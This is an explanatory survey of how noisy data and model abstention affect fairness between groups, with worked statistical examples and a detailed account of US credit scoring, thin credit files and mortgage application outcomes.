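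A standardised test can reduce this gap. Suppose both groups in the table take a test that measures ability with an error variance of 1. The share of the variance in ability that the predictions capture rises from 50% to 67% in the well-documented group and from 25% to 57% in the poorly documented one. The share of people whose predicted ability is above a cutoff of 1 rises from 7.9% to 11.0% in the well-documented group and from 2.3% to 9.3% in the poorly documented one.

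However, a compulsory test excludes anyone who hasn't taken it. At this cutoff, requiring the test would let in fewer members of the poorly documented group than not requiring it if less than about a quarter of them had access to it. Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in their model. They also cite an estimate that for every ten poor students with college-ready scores, another five would reach that standard but take neither of the main American tests. If the same share of the poorly documented group, two thirds, had access to the test, requiring it would still let in more of them in this example.

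These results depend on the college discounting noisy evidence. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies selectors who rank people by raw scores, either because they don't know which scores are noisier or because they refuse to use group membership. If the information in the table came from a single noisy test, the raw scores would have a standard deviation of 1.41 in the well-documented group and 2 in the poorly documented one. A raw cutoff of 2 would then pass 7.9% of the well-documented group and 15.9% of the poorly documented one, so the group that is harder to assess would have the advantage.

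*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) compares ranking people by raw scores with ranking them by best estimates of their quality, which account for noise in the scores. When places are scarce, ranking by raw scores under-selects the group with less noise, while ranking by best estimates under-selects the group with more. In the simplest case, where the groups differ only in noise, equal selection rates raise the average quality of the people chosen by raw scores but lower it when the selector already uses best estimates. Noisier scores therefore exclude people only when the selector adjusts for the noise, as a model trained to predict accurately normally does.

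### Objectives that penalise uncertainty

Some selectors go further and mark people down for being hard to assess. Aigner and Cain considered a risk-averse employer that ranks workers by

$$E(q \mid y) - k\,\text{Var}(q \mid y)$$

where $k$ measures its dislike of risk. For the groups in the table, the remaining variance is 0.5 for well-documented people and 0.75 for poorly documented ones. With $k = 1$, two people with the same best estimate of 1 count as 0.5 and 0.25. The penalty applies at every level of ability, so it can also remove the advantage of a lenient cutoff. At a cutoff of −1, the pass rates fall from 92% and 98% to 76% and 69%.

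Aigner and Cain doubted that employers' aversion to risk was strong enough to explain actual pay gaps. Large firms can spread risk over many workers, and less cautious employers can profit by hiring people whom others undervalue. A large pay penalty would also give someone a reason to develop a better test.

Loans differ from wages because a borrower either repays or defaults. If the probability of repaying is $p$, the variance of the outcome is $p(1-p)$, so a penalty on variance treats two applicants with the same $p$ equally. They can still be treated differently if the lender penalizes uncertainty about $p$ itself, for example by acting on the most pessimistic of its models. It would then give the baker, on whom all ten models agreed, a 0.5 chance of repaying and the courier, on whom they split, a 0.1 chance, although their average scores are equal. This caution makes some sense if the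 same modelling error could affect thousands of loans at once, because making more loans would not average it out.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The table shows noise lowering a group's approval rate when the cutoff is above the group's average and raising it when the cutoff is below, but this pattern depends on bell-shaped scores. Suppose half of a group has a 0.9 probability of repaying and half has 0.1. Better data then split the people at 0.9 equally between 1.0 and 0.8. At a cutoff of 0.85, far above the group's average of 0.5, the approval rate falls from 50% to 25%. More information can therefore exclude more people even when the cutoff is high, although the lender still gains from it.

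Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, prove a more general result without assuming normality. If interviews are costly and one group's records are more informative for every purpose, any employer that won't interview that group also won't interview an equally skilled group with less informative records. If neither group's records are more informative for every purpose, some employers may favour one group and some the other. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) uses a different model and finds the opposite preference at the invitation stage. If both groups' signals are precise enough, a selector with one application slot would rather invite someone from the group with noisier signals, even though that group has a lower approval rate in screening.

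The results also change if scores are badly calibrated. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) models employers who can be wrong about a group's average skill. Suppose 40% of workers produce 1 and the rest produce 0, but employers believe that 60% produce 1. Workers with uninformative records all earn 0.6, while fully informative records would bring average pay down to 0.4. Poor records thus raise average pay for a group that employers overrate and lower it for a group they underrate. Similarly, a lender with a cutoff of 0.8 would refuse everyone without a credit file if it believed that 65% of them repaid, even if the true figure were 85%.

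Some evidence suggests that noise differs between groups. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of American consumer credit, estimates that the standard deviation of credit-score noise is about twice as high for minority consumers. In its model, this difference accounts for roughly half of the estimated disparities in credit access.

*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) provides a less direct test. The researchers sent American employers 36,880 applications from fictional graduates, with randomly assigned names and credentials. If employers find it harder to judge applicants who are not white men, verifiable credentials should help those applicants more. In jobs where employers rely on checkable criteria, an internship in sales and client work narrowed the callback gap with white men by 4.1 percentage points, and programming and data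 skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. In jobs that depend more on subjective judgement, neither credential narrowed the gap. The researchers explain this with a model in which employers give more weight to subjective impressions in such jobs. But the same pattern could arise if prejudiced employers have more freedom to act on their preferences in those jobs, and the experiment did not directly measure how noisy employers' impressions were.

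## Does abstaining widen the gaps between groups?

A system that abstains can treat a group badly in two ways. Its decisions about the group may be wrong more often than its decisions about other people, or it may leave more of the group without a decision. Either can happen without the other. In Kuzucu and colleagues' artificial data, for example, the network was equally accurate for both groups, but a confidence threshold would have left most of one group without a decision.

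Most of the research is about the first harm, and much of it builds on experiments by Jones and colleagues, who measured each group's accuracy as a model abstained more often.

### Accuracy in the worst-off group

Jones and colleagues chose five datasets that can mislead a model. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to identify blond hair. The blond people pictured are mostly women, so a model can score well by relying partly on gender. It then does badly on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

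| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as abstention rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lung? | A chest tube or other device in the X-ray | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Mixed |
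| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Each group is defined by the true answer and whether the clue is present, so blond men are one group and blond women another. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every case. The researchers trained ordinary neural networks to do well on average, without information about the groups, and then raised the confidence threshold.

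On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell even as the average rose, because the model's most confident predictions about that group were the most likely to be wrong. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose in every group, but by different amounts. When the model answered only half the cases instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 percentage points to 20.

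The researchers repeated the tests with a second measure of confidence, Monte Carlo dropout. It runs the same network several times with random parts switched off, and counts the model as confident if the probabilities barely change. The pattern was similar, though worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell more.

### Why more caution can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. For two classes they measure confidence as

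$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the model's preferred answer. This is 0 for a coin toss and 1 when $p$ is about 0.88. At a threshold $\tau$, the system abstains on everyone whose margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of a group with a margin of at most $m$, the group's selective accuracy is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}$$

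The numerator counts confident correct predictions, and the denominator adds the confident mistakes. A higher threshold shrinks both, so accuracy rises only if the mistakes shrink faster in proportion. Suppose three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 but different averages:

| Average margin | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy at a threshold of 1 | Coverage at a threshold of 1 |
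|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33% |

The third group starts below 50%, and abstaining lowers its accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that, for any symmetric and left-log-concave distribution of margins, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if the model gets at least half the group right at full coverage, and falls steadily otherwise. Left-log-concave means that the logarithm of $F$ bends downwards everywhere to the left of the mean. Many distributions, including normal distributions, meet both conditions.

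The theorem fits CelebA, where the model classified fewer than half of the worst group correctly. It doesn't cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where accuracy in the worst group started above 50% but the margins had a long tail of confident mistakes. On those two datasets, the group's accuracy rose and then fell as the model abstained more.

A working model can be less than 50% accurate on a yes-or-no question for one of these groups, because the groups are partly defined by the right answer. A lender's equivalent of blond men would be recent migrants who would repay, rather than recent migrants in general. A model could be right about most recent migrants and still wrongly predict default for most of those who would repay.

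### How much of the gap comes from abstaining

When groups start with different accuracies, the gap between them might widen under any method of abstaining, so Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical one, the group-agnostic reference. At every threshold, the reference makes as many correct and as many incorrect predictions as the real system, but it picks them at random from all the correct and incorrect predictions, regardless of group. Nobody could build it, because it requires knowing in advance which predictions are wrong.

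If the first two groups in the table are equally large, the threshold widens the accuracy gap between them from 24 points to 27. The group-agnostic reference would narrow the gap to 15 points, with accuracies of 92% and 77%. The real systems in the experiments also did substantially worse than this reference for the worst group.

Jones and colleagues also derived a condition that a system must meet if its worst group is to do at least as well as under the reference at every threshold. It applies when the worst group's accuracy is above 50%:

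$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{\text{error}_{\text{others}}}{\text{error}_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $f(0)$ is the density of a group's margins at zero, which determines how quickly the group loses predictions when the threshold first rises. To pass the test, a worst group with twice the error rate of another group must lose predictions at least twice as fast. In the example, the second group has 2.5 times the error rate of the first but only 1.6 times the density, so it fails.

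When the confidence threshold is low, a system can give the group with the lowest accuracy its share of the improvement in accuracy only by leaving a larger proportion of that group undecided.

### Training for the worst group

One remedy is to narrow the accuracy gaps between groups before the model starts abstaining. Jones and colleagues retrained their networks with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss in the worst-performing group instead of the average loss over everyone. The gaps at full coverage shrank considerably. As the model abstained more, the worst group's accuracy then rose about as fast as under the group-agnostic reference, although it fell slightly short on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

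Two other groups in MultiNLI still lost accuracy at very low coverage. The researchers read the 20 examples from those groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 were mislabeled, so much of the drop came from labeling errors. The main practical obstacle to group DRO is that training with it requires knowing everyone's group.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) emphasizes the threshold over training. It used Waterbirds and CelebA to test systems that return a set of possible answers and aim to include the right one 90% of the time. In one setting with a single threshold for all groups, the sets contained the right species for 89% of all pictures but only 51% of pictures of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each group raised the worst group's coverage, the share of its pictures whose sets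 contained the right answer, by up to 34.5 percentage points without retraining. With separate thresholds, the choice of training method changed that coverage by at most 2.4 points, compared with up to 35.8 points under the shared threshold.

Octadion and colleagues attribute both their result and that of Jones and colleagues to applying one threshold to two different distributions of scores. Their study measures how often a set includes the right answer, rather than how accurate a model is after abstaining, so it isn't a direct replication. A set that lists both species leaves the bird undecided, as abstaining does, so listing more options can make a group's sets more reliable but less informative.

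All of these experiments used images or text, and most used data in which a misleading clue was already known to cause errors. An applicant's income and repayment history may not contain such a clue.

### Tests on records of people

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* reports experiments on data closer to screening, with a different reason to abstain. The researchers trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models predict one outcome for a person and $B_0$ predict the other, the self-consistency of the prediction is

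$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency is the chance that two models picked at random agree about a person. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. The researchers required a self-consistency of at least 0.75. With 101 models, the system gives the majority's prediction if at most 14 models disagree with it, and abstains otherwise.

On American census data, a typical single model was wrong about incomes 17% of the time. The abstaining system was wrong in 8% of the cases it decided, and the error rate among the cases it set aside was close to 40%. The effect on the gaps between groups was less consistent:

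| Data and groups | Type of error | Typical single model | With abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes: women / men | False negatives | 5.3% / 11.6% | 3.5% / 7.6% |
| New York mortgages, 2017: Hispanic or Latino applicants / others | False negatives | 10.1% / 9.4% | 3.3% / 2.2% |
| COMPAS: non-white / white defendants | False positives | 14.7% / 12.6% | 11.4% / 8.4% |

Abstaining lowered all six error rates. The gap between groups narrowed from 6.3 percentage points to 4.1 in the census data, but widened from 0.7 to 1.1 in the mortgage data and from 2.1 to 3.0 in the COMPAS data. The COMPAS gaps varied so much between test samples that the increase may be due to chance. In the census data, both groups' error rates fell by about a third, so the rate for men fell by more percentage points mainly because it started higher.

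The percentages in the table are probably shares of everyone in each group, not just of high earners. If so, the men's rate is higher partly because more men had high incomes to miss. In similar census data, Chen and colleagues' model missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men, and both shares were far above the table's percentages.

The researchers concluded that most of the standard datasets are close to fair once the arbitrariness of predictions is accounted for. They based this mainly on how small the gaps were after averaging over many models. Individual models had very different error rates for different groups, so a study that tested only a few of them could report a large gap by accident. This does not contradict Jones and colleagues, who asked whether the gap in a given model grows as its threshold rises, as it did in two of the three cases above.

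The team also tried a version in which each of the 101 voters was itself the majority vote of many models. This settled more disagreements before the system had to abstain, so fewer people were left undecided, and the rates for men and women were more similar. But the error rate on the census cases it decided rose from 8% to 14%. On the mortgage data, the gap grew to 2.2 points.

### A benchmark with less encouraging results

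*FairlyUncertain*, a benchmark by Rosenblatt and Witter, tested abstention on five datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, including COMPAS and a German credit dataset. It compared several measures of uncertainty with a control that abstained at random. Any change in fairness that also appears under random abstention can't be credited to the uncertainty estimates.

On a task of predicting incomes from American survey data, the most accurate abstaining method set aside 17% of people and cut the error rate from 22% to 18%. Random abstention left it at 22%. The fairness results barely moved:

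| Method | Error rate | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in error rates (equalised odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 22% | 18 points | 17 points |
| Random abstention | 22% | 17 points | 15 points |
| Abstention on the most uncertain | 18% | 19 points | 15 points |
| No abstention, thresholds set for equal favourable predictions | 23% | 3 points | 14 points |

Across the datasets, abstaining sometimes narrowed the gap between groups in favourable predictions and sometimes widened it, with no reliable pattern. Rosenblatt and Witter wrote that their results seem to directly contradict a main claim of *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They also criticised the self-consistency score because it changed considerably for some people when they altered a model setting that should have had little effect.

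### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Suppose the lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and its probabilities are perfectly calibrated for both. In group A, 600 people have a 0.9 probability of repaying, 200 have 0.6 and 200 have 0.1. In group B, the numbers are 300, 200 and 500. A confidence threshold of 0.8 leaves the 200 people at 0.6 undecided in each group.

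| | Group A, no threshold | Group A, threshold 0.8 | Group B, no threshold | Group B, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 84% | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| Predictions of "repay" | 80% | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Good payers wrongly predicted to default | 2.9% | 3.6% | 11.4% | 15.6% |

Abstaining helps both groups equally on the measure in the first row, but on the measure in the second, the gap in favourable predictions grows from 30 points to 37.5. The groups repay at different rates, and restricting the system to confident predictions does not stop its predictions from reflecting that difference. *FairlyUncertain* uses the second measure, so its finding is compatible with large gains in accuracy for every group.

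The third row covers only people who would repay, much as Jones and colleagues formed groups by the true answer. Abstaining lowers accuracy for good payers in both groups, and the gap between the groups grows from about 8 points to 12. In each group, the threshold sets aside 120 good payers whom the model classified correctly, but it keeps the ones the model confidently misjudged, 20 in group A and 50 in group B. Accuracy for good payers can therefore fall even if the model is calibrated and classifies most of them correctly before it abstains.

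Abstaining more can't lower a model's accuracy for a whole demographic group if the model is calibrated within that group. The accuracy of the remaining predictions then equals their average confidence, which can't fall as the confidence threshold rises. If a lender's accuracy for women as a group fell as it abstained more, that would be evidence that its model is poorly calibrated for women.

The effect of abstaining also depends on what causes the errors. A misleading clue ranks a group's predictions in the wrong order, with mistakes among the most confident. Rabanser and Papernot call this part of a classifier's shortfall "ranking error," and raising the threshold can't correct it. Self-consistency may miss it too, because if all 101 models learn the same misleading clue, they will agree on the wrong answer. Abstaining when the models disagree works best against errors that depend on which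 people happened to be in the training sample.

Operators can also write a fairness requirement into the rule for abstaining, as *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) does. On German credit data, abstaining on only 1% of cases made the predictions significantly fairer between the sexes without reducing accuracy. The studies that found little or no benefit mostly used uncertainty alone to decide when to abstain.

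### Who is left undecided more often

There is less evidence on the second harm. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* found that models abstained more often for men than for women in the census data, and about equally often between ethnic groups in the mortgage data. The paper describes unequal rates as uncommon. In *FairlyUncertain*, the people the models made predictions about mostly resembled the whole population, with one clear exception in census data. The largest differences tended to be in protected characteristics such as sex and marital status.

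Whether abstaining widens gaps depends on which groups are compared, as an example from education shows. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will answer mathematics questions, with the threshold set so that the models abstained on 20% of cases. Abstention rates were 19–22% for girls, boys and pupils who gave no gender. They were higher for older pupils, at 22–29% in Years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in Years 5 to 8, probably because older pupils get harder questions. The paper doesn't class this as unfair, since the models didn't abstain on any group more often than the difficulty of its questions would explain. Older pupils who needed a prediction would still be less likely to get one.

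O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, expect minorities to fare worse. They sorted people in the census data into sets with identical records. Among non-white people, 37% belonged to sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. With so few similar cases, a cautious estimate stays closer to 50%. A standard Bayesian formula for a group in which $K$ out of $N$ people repaid is

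$$\hat{p} = \frac{K+1}{N+2}$$

If 9 out of 10 similar borrowers repaid, the estimate is 0.83. If 900 out of 1,000 did, it is 0.90. With a threshold of 0.85, the system would leave a new applicant undecided in the first case and approve the same applicant in the second.

This argument is about small samples, and those percentages don't measure abstention. O'Neill and Costello also explain that ordinary models may behave differently because they merge small groups into larger ones to avoid overfitting to a few cases. An unusual applicant may then get the majority's confident prediction. The model doesn't abstain on that applicant, but its decision is more likely to be wrong. Whether a small group is harmed by abstention or by wrong decisions therefore depends partly on how much the developer has simplified the model.

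Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on hiring materials in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They gave nine language models, all from 2025 or earlier, pairs of artificial résumés and let the models decline to choose. When one candidate was clearly better qualified, a median of 93% of the models' errors were failures to choose, and the rest were choices of the weaker candidate. Error rates in these pairs were similar across race and gender.

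When the two candidates were equally qualified, the models should have abstained, but they often picked one. If the résumés mentioned race or gender explicitly, for example through an award, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of comparisons and members of the other groups in 24% on average. Allowing the models to abstain changed the relative selection rates, but women and Black candidates were still selected more often. The models abstained by stating no preference, without any confidence threshold, so the results are only indirect evidence about systems that use one.

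Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, because an abstention harms a qualified candidate less than a rejection. This assumes that someone then reviews the file. Many of the people set aside may not have needed a second look. In a test on 216 artificial interview answers, *When AI Should Not Decide* added a rule that the system must defer if rewording an answer changes its recommendation. The system deferred 11 more decisions, 10 of which had agreed with the reference judgement.

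Researchers disagree about whether unequal abstention is a harm in its own right. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* suggests that passing more of one group's cases to another decision process is arguably better than making worse and more arbitrary predictions about them. Sargeant and colleagues argue that the other process can have drawbacks too. If two equally creditworthy people get different procedures because the model has less data on one of their groups, they argue, the difference can count as a detriment under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even before anyone decides the application. Their argument relies on a hypothetical credit model. Accuracy figures cannot settle the disagreement because they leave out what happens to people whose cases the model does not decide.

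Rabanser and Papernot also raise the possibility that an institution might deliberately abstain on people it prefers not to serve. It could then cite the model's uncertainty as a neutral reason for their longer wait, and a difference in abstention rates between groups would not by itself reveal the motive.

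## What happens to uncertain applicants in lending?

A loan application in the United States can stall at several points because the lender doesn't know enough, though lenders rarely call any of these steps abstention. Suppose the newly arrived pharmacist described earlier is living in Ohio and wants a mortgage.

### From application to decision

The lender sends the applicant's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number to a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and payments. The bureau looks for a matching file, but it may find none, or only part of her history. If a card company reported her account under a misspelt surname, the bureau might hold that account in a "fragment file", separate from her main one.

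A scoring formula then checks whether the file meets its minimum requirements. If it does, the formula turns it into a score, usually between 300 and 850. The lender enters the score, her income, her debts and the details of the house into underwriting software. Many mortgage lenders use programs from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy home loans.

The software recommends approval for strong applications and returns some version of "refer" or "caution" for most others. On a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration, "refer" means an underwriter has to assess the application by hand, usually with tighter limits on debt relative to income. A referral doesn't show that the software was uncertain, because the software refers applicants it rates as poor risks as well as those it can't classify confidently. A selective classifier would predict default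 for the poor risks and abstain only on the others.

The underwriter asks for payslips, tax returns and bank statements. The pharmacist has one American tax return, and most of her savings are in a foreign account. She might get the loan, a smaller offer or a refusal. She might also give up or miss a deadline. Applications for credit cards and personal loans can go through the whole sequence in seconds, and the online lender Upstart publishes the share of its loans that involve no human.

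### Files that produce no score

A credit record can be too sparse or too old to score. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) calls a record "insufficient" if it has too few accounts with enough payment history, and "stale" if it shows no recent activity. A retired man who paid off his house in 2011 and has used cash ever since could have a stale record despite a long history of on-time payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that published the report, calls people with no record at all "credit invisible."

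Credit-scoring formulas have different minimum requirements. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) explains that FICO, the most commonly used score, requires accounts that have been open for at least six months and updated within the last six. VantageScore 4.0, a rival, has neither restriction. If the pharmacist's only account is a four-month-old credit card, she could have a VantageScore but no FICO score, and a lender that uses only FICO would find her unscorable.

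The formula's minimum rules set cases aside differently from the confidence threshold in earlier sections. The formula applies these rules before it estimates any probability, so applicants can fail them even if most people with similar records repay.

### How many adults have no score

The CFPB's figures for 2010 and 2020 are as follows:

| Share of US adults | 2010, as published in 2015 | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
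|---|---|---|---|
| Scored record | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Stale record | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Insufficient record | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

In 2020, about 7.0 million adults had no credit record, and about 25 million more (9.8%) had a record but no score. Together they made up roughly one adult in eight.

The correction roughly halved the 2010 estimate of people without records, from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. The CFPB's original sample had left out records that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the agency counted people with such records as having none. The 2015 report had also wrongly counted files containing only lenders' inquiries as credit records. Kambara removed those files, which raised the share of people without records from 11.0% to 12.0%, and the fuller data then lowered it to 5.8%.

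Most of the people who moved between categories still had no score, so the share of adults without a score in 2010 fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. The correction matters more for choosing a remedy than for counting the people affected, because someone with a stale record or an old debt in collection has a different problem from someone with no record at the bureau.

The 2015 report is also the source of the familiar finding that Black and Hispanic adults are much more likely than white adults to have no credit record. That finding uses the uncorrected data, and the June 2025 correction doesn't replace it because Kambara left differences between groups for later work.

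Bakker and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, using credit records linked to census and tax data. Among 35-year-olds in 2020, 95% of Black and Hispanic people had a credit file, compared with 97% of white people. About 93% of Black and Hispanic people had a VantageScore, compared with 96% of white people and 89% of American Indians and Alaska Natives. Scores were also less common among people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes (91%) than among those whose parents were in the top fifth (98%). The shares of people with a score would be lower under FICO's stricter rules.

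These data fit poorly with the CFPB's overall figure. Bakker and colleagues found that 7% to 9% of people aged 30 or 50 with a Social Security number had no file, which they described as consistent with the old estimate of 11%. Part of the difference may arise because they matched individuals, while the CFPB subtracted the number of records from the number of adults. Any duplicate record the CFPB fails to remove lowers its count of people without records by one. But Bakker and colleagues' figure may be too high, because some of the people without a match may have left the country.

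We would learn little about the pharmacist from either source. Bakker and colleagues' main population sample includes only people who appeared in the 2000 or 2010 census, so it excludes recent arrivals.

### Uncertain applicants who do have scores

Even applicants with a credit score can be hard to classify. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 47% of white people and 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some debt within four years. A lender using only the score to predict this outcome would be only slightly more than 50% confident. It could predict default on a single mortgage more confidently, because that is much rarer.

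In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson used the TransUnion credit records of 50 million people to study how much less informative credit scores are for some groups. They inferred minority status from names and addresses, and defined low-income applicants as the bottom quarter by income. Since nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have handled a mortgage, they checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line in the next two years.

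They measured accuracy mainly with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen applicant who won't default above a randomly chosen applicant who will. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC was 7% lower for minorities than for others and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones. If a score ranked 85 of every 100 such pairs correctly in one group, an AUC 7% lower would mean it ranked about 79 correctly in the other.

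The gap may arise because a model trained on everyone mostly fits the majority. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit report. They tried a separate model for each group, then a single model that gave the groups equal weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much, which is good evidence that the form of the model is not the main cause, at least for groups this large.

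The contents of the files mattered more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with thin files of one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14 accounts, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The AUC was also lower for people with a serious past default, at 0.72 compared with 0.82 for those with none, and such defaults were about twice as common among minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson sorted files into nine types by thickness, past defaults and whether a thick file included a mortgage. Differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% to 53% of the AUC gaps.

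The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding payday-loan records didn't shrink it. These records were tested because payday lenders often don't report to the main bureaus, and minority and low-income applicants were suspected of borrowing more from them. The May 2021 version of *How Costly is Noise?* suggested that unreported defaults and less predictable finances might both contribute. The June 2021 version has the same headline results but puts more weight on unpredictability, which could arise, for instance, because some people's incomes are more exposed to recessions. If that is right, about half the gap is aleatoric, and better credit files alone would not remove that half. *Reducing Racial Disparities in Consumer Credit* cites a 2024 version, which was still a working paper.

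### What more precise scores might change

To find out how much noise affects approvals, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender. It sees a credit score $s_1$ and a second signal $s_2$ that stands for everything else, such as income and savings. Each equals the applicant's true creditworthiness plus random noise. The lender's best estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{h_0\mu + h_1 s_1 + h_2 s_2}{h_0 + h_1 + h_2}$$

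where $\mu$ is the average in the applicant's group, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the precisions of the two signals (one divided by the variance of the noise), and $h_0$ is one divided by the variance of creditworthiness within the group. This extends Aigner and Cain's formula to two signals.

The calculation also requires knowing how often borrowers who barely qualify default. Blattner and Nelson estimated this from the timing of regulators' examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans shortly before an examination. For example, if a bank makes 10 extra loans and sees three extra defaults, the default rate among these borrowers is 30%. The estimated rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so there was little sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk.

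The standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, so their scores were only about a fifth as precise. When Blattner and Nelson made the scores equally precise in the model, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing around half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer refusals of people the lender would have approved if it had known their true risk.

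Equal precision helped low-income applicants much less. It narrowed their approval gap by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores also revealed weak applicants whom lenders had been approving. This estimate is also less reliable because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to low-income applicants.

In another simulation, the lender had only the credit score, and the gaps in mistaken refusals grew. Payslips, savings and other evidence therefore seem to help disadvantaged applicants on average. This supports referral if the applicant can supply the evidence and someone uses it.

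The study counted people as rejected if they applied for a mortgage and had no new one within three quarters. That includes anyone who withdrew or never completed the paperwork, so the 35% approval rate does not reflect only lenders' decisions.

Bakker and colleagues give a reason to doubt that better prediction would always narrow racial gaps. At the same score, Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than white borrowers, so a score that captured this difference would lower Black borrowers' scores on average. Yet among people who had no serious delinquency in the next four years, Black people's scores had been 71 points lower on average than white people's. Both can be true because imperfect scores pull good borrowers towards their group's average, as Reich showed. More precise scores can help those borrowers even if they don't raise the group's average. The 8-point gain comes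 from a simulation of mortgage lending and may not apply to credit cards or car loans.

### Applications that are neither approved nor denied

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. It can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's sample letter lists "no credit file" and "limited credit experience" among the possible reasons.

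If the pharmacist's application lacks something she could provide, the lender can refuse it as incomplete or send her a notice of incompleteness. In the notice, the lender has to list the missing information, set a reasonable deadline and warn her that it will drop the application if she doesn't respond. If she misses the deadline, the lender owes her no further explanation.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most mortgage lenders to report how each application ended, using numbered codes:

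| What happens to the application | What Regulation B requires | Mortgage-data code |
|---|---|---|
| The lender approves it, but the applicant turns down the loan | Notice of approval | 2, approved but not accepted |
| The lender refuses it | Notice of adverse action, with reasons or the right to request them | 3, denied |
| The applicant expressly withdraws it before a decision | No notice | 4, withdrawn |
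| The applicant doesn't answer a notice of incompleteness in time | No further notice | 5, closed for incompleteness |

Code 5 comes closest to exclusion as defined here, because the applicant ends up without a loan and nobody has found her unsuitable. It is an imperfect measure because some of these applicants would have been poor risks and others may have borrowed elsewhere. Code 4 mixes people who found a better rate with people who gave up after repeated requests for documents.

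Lenders also have some choice over which code they report. If a lender sends a notice of incompleteness, gets no answer and then sends a refusal on the same ground, it may report the application as either denied or closed for incompleteness, so two lenders could treat applicants identically and report different denial rates. The public data also omit the underwriting software's recommendation, so outside researchers can't check what became of the people it referred. There is no comparable public record for credit cards, car loans or personal loans.

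### Who drops out

The best evidence on incomplete applications comes from *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025), which examined more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and looked separately at incomplete files, withdrawals, denials and approved loans that borrowers turned down. After adjusting for differences between applicants, loans, lenders and neighbourhoods, it found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than white borrowers to have incomplete applications. If 4% of white borrowers' applications were incomplete, between 5% and 6% of similar Black borrowers' applications would be.

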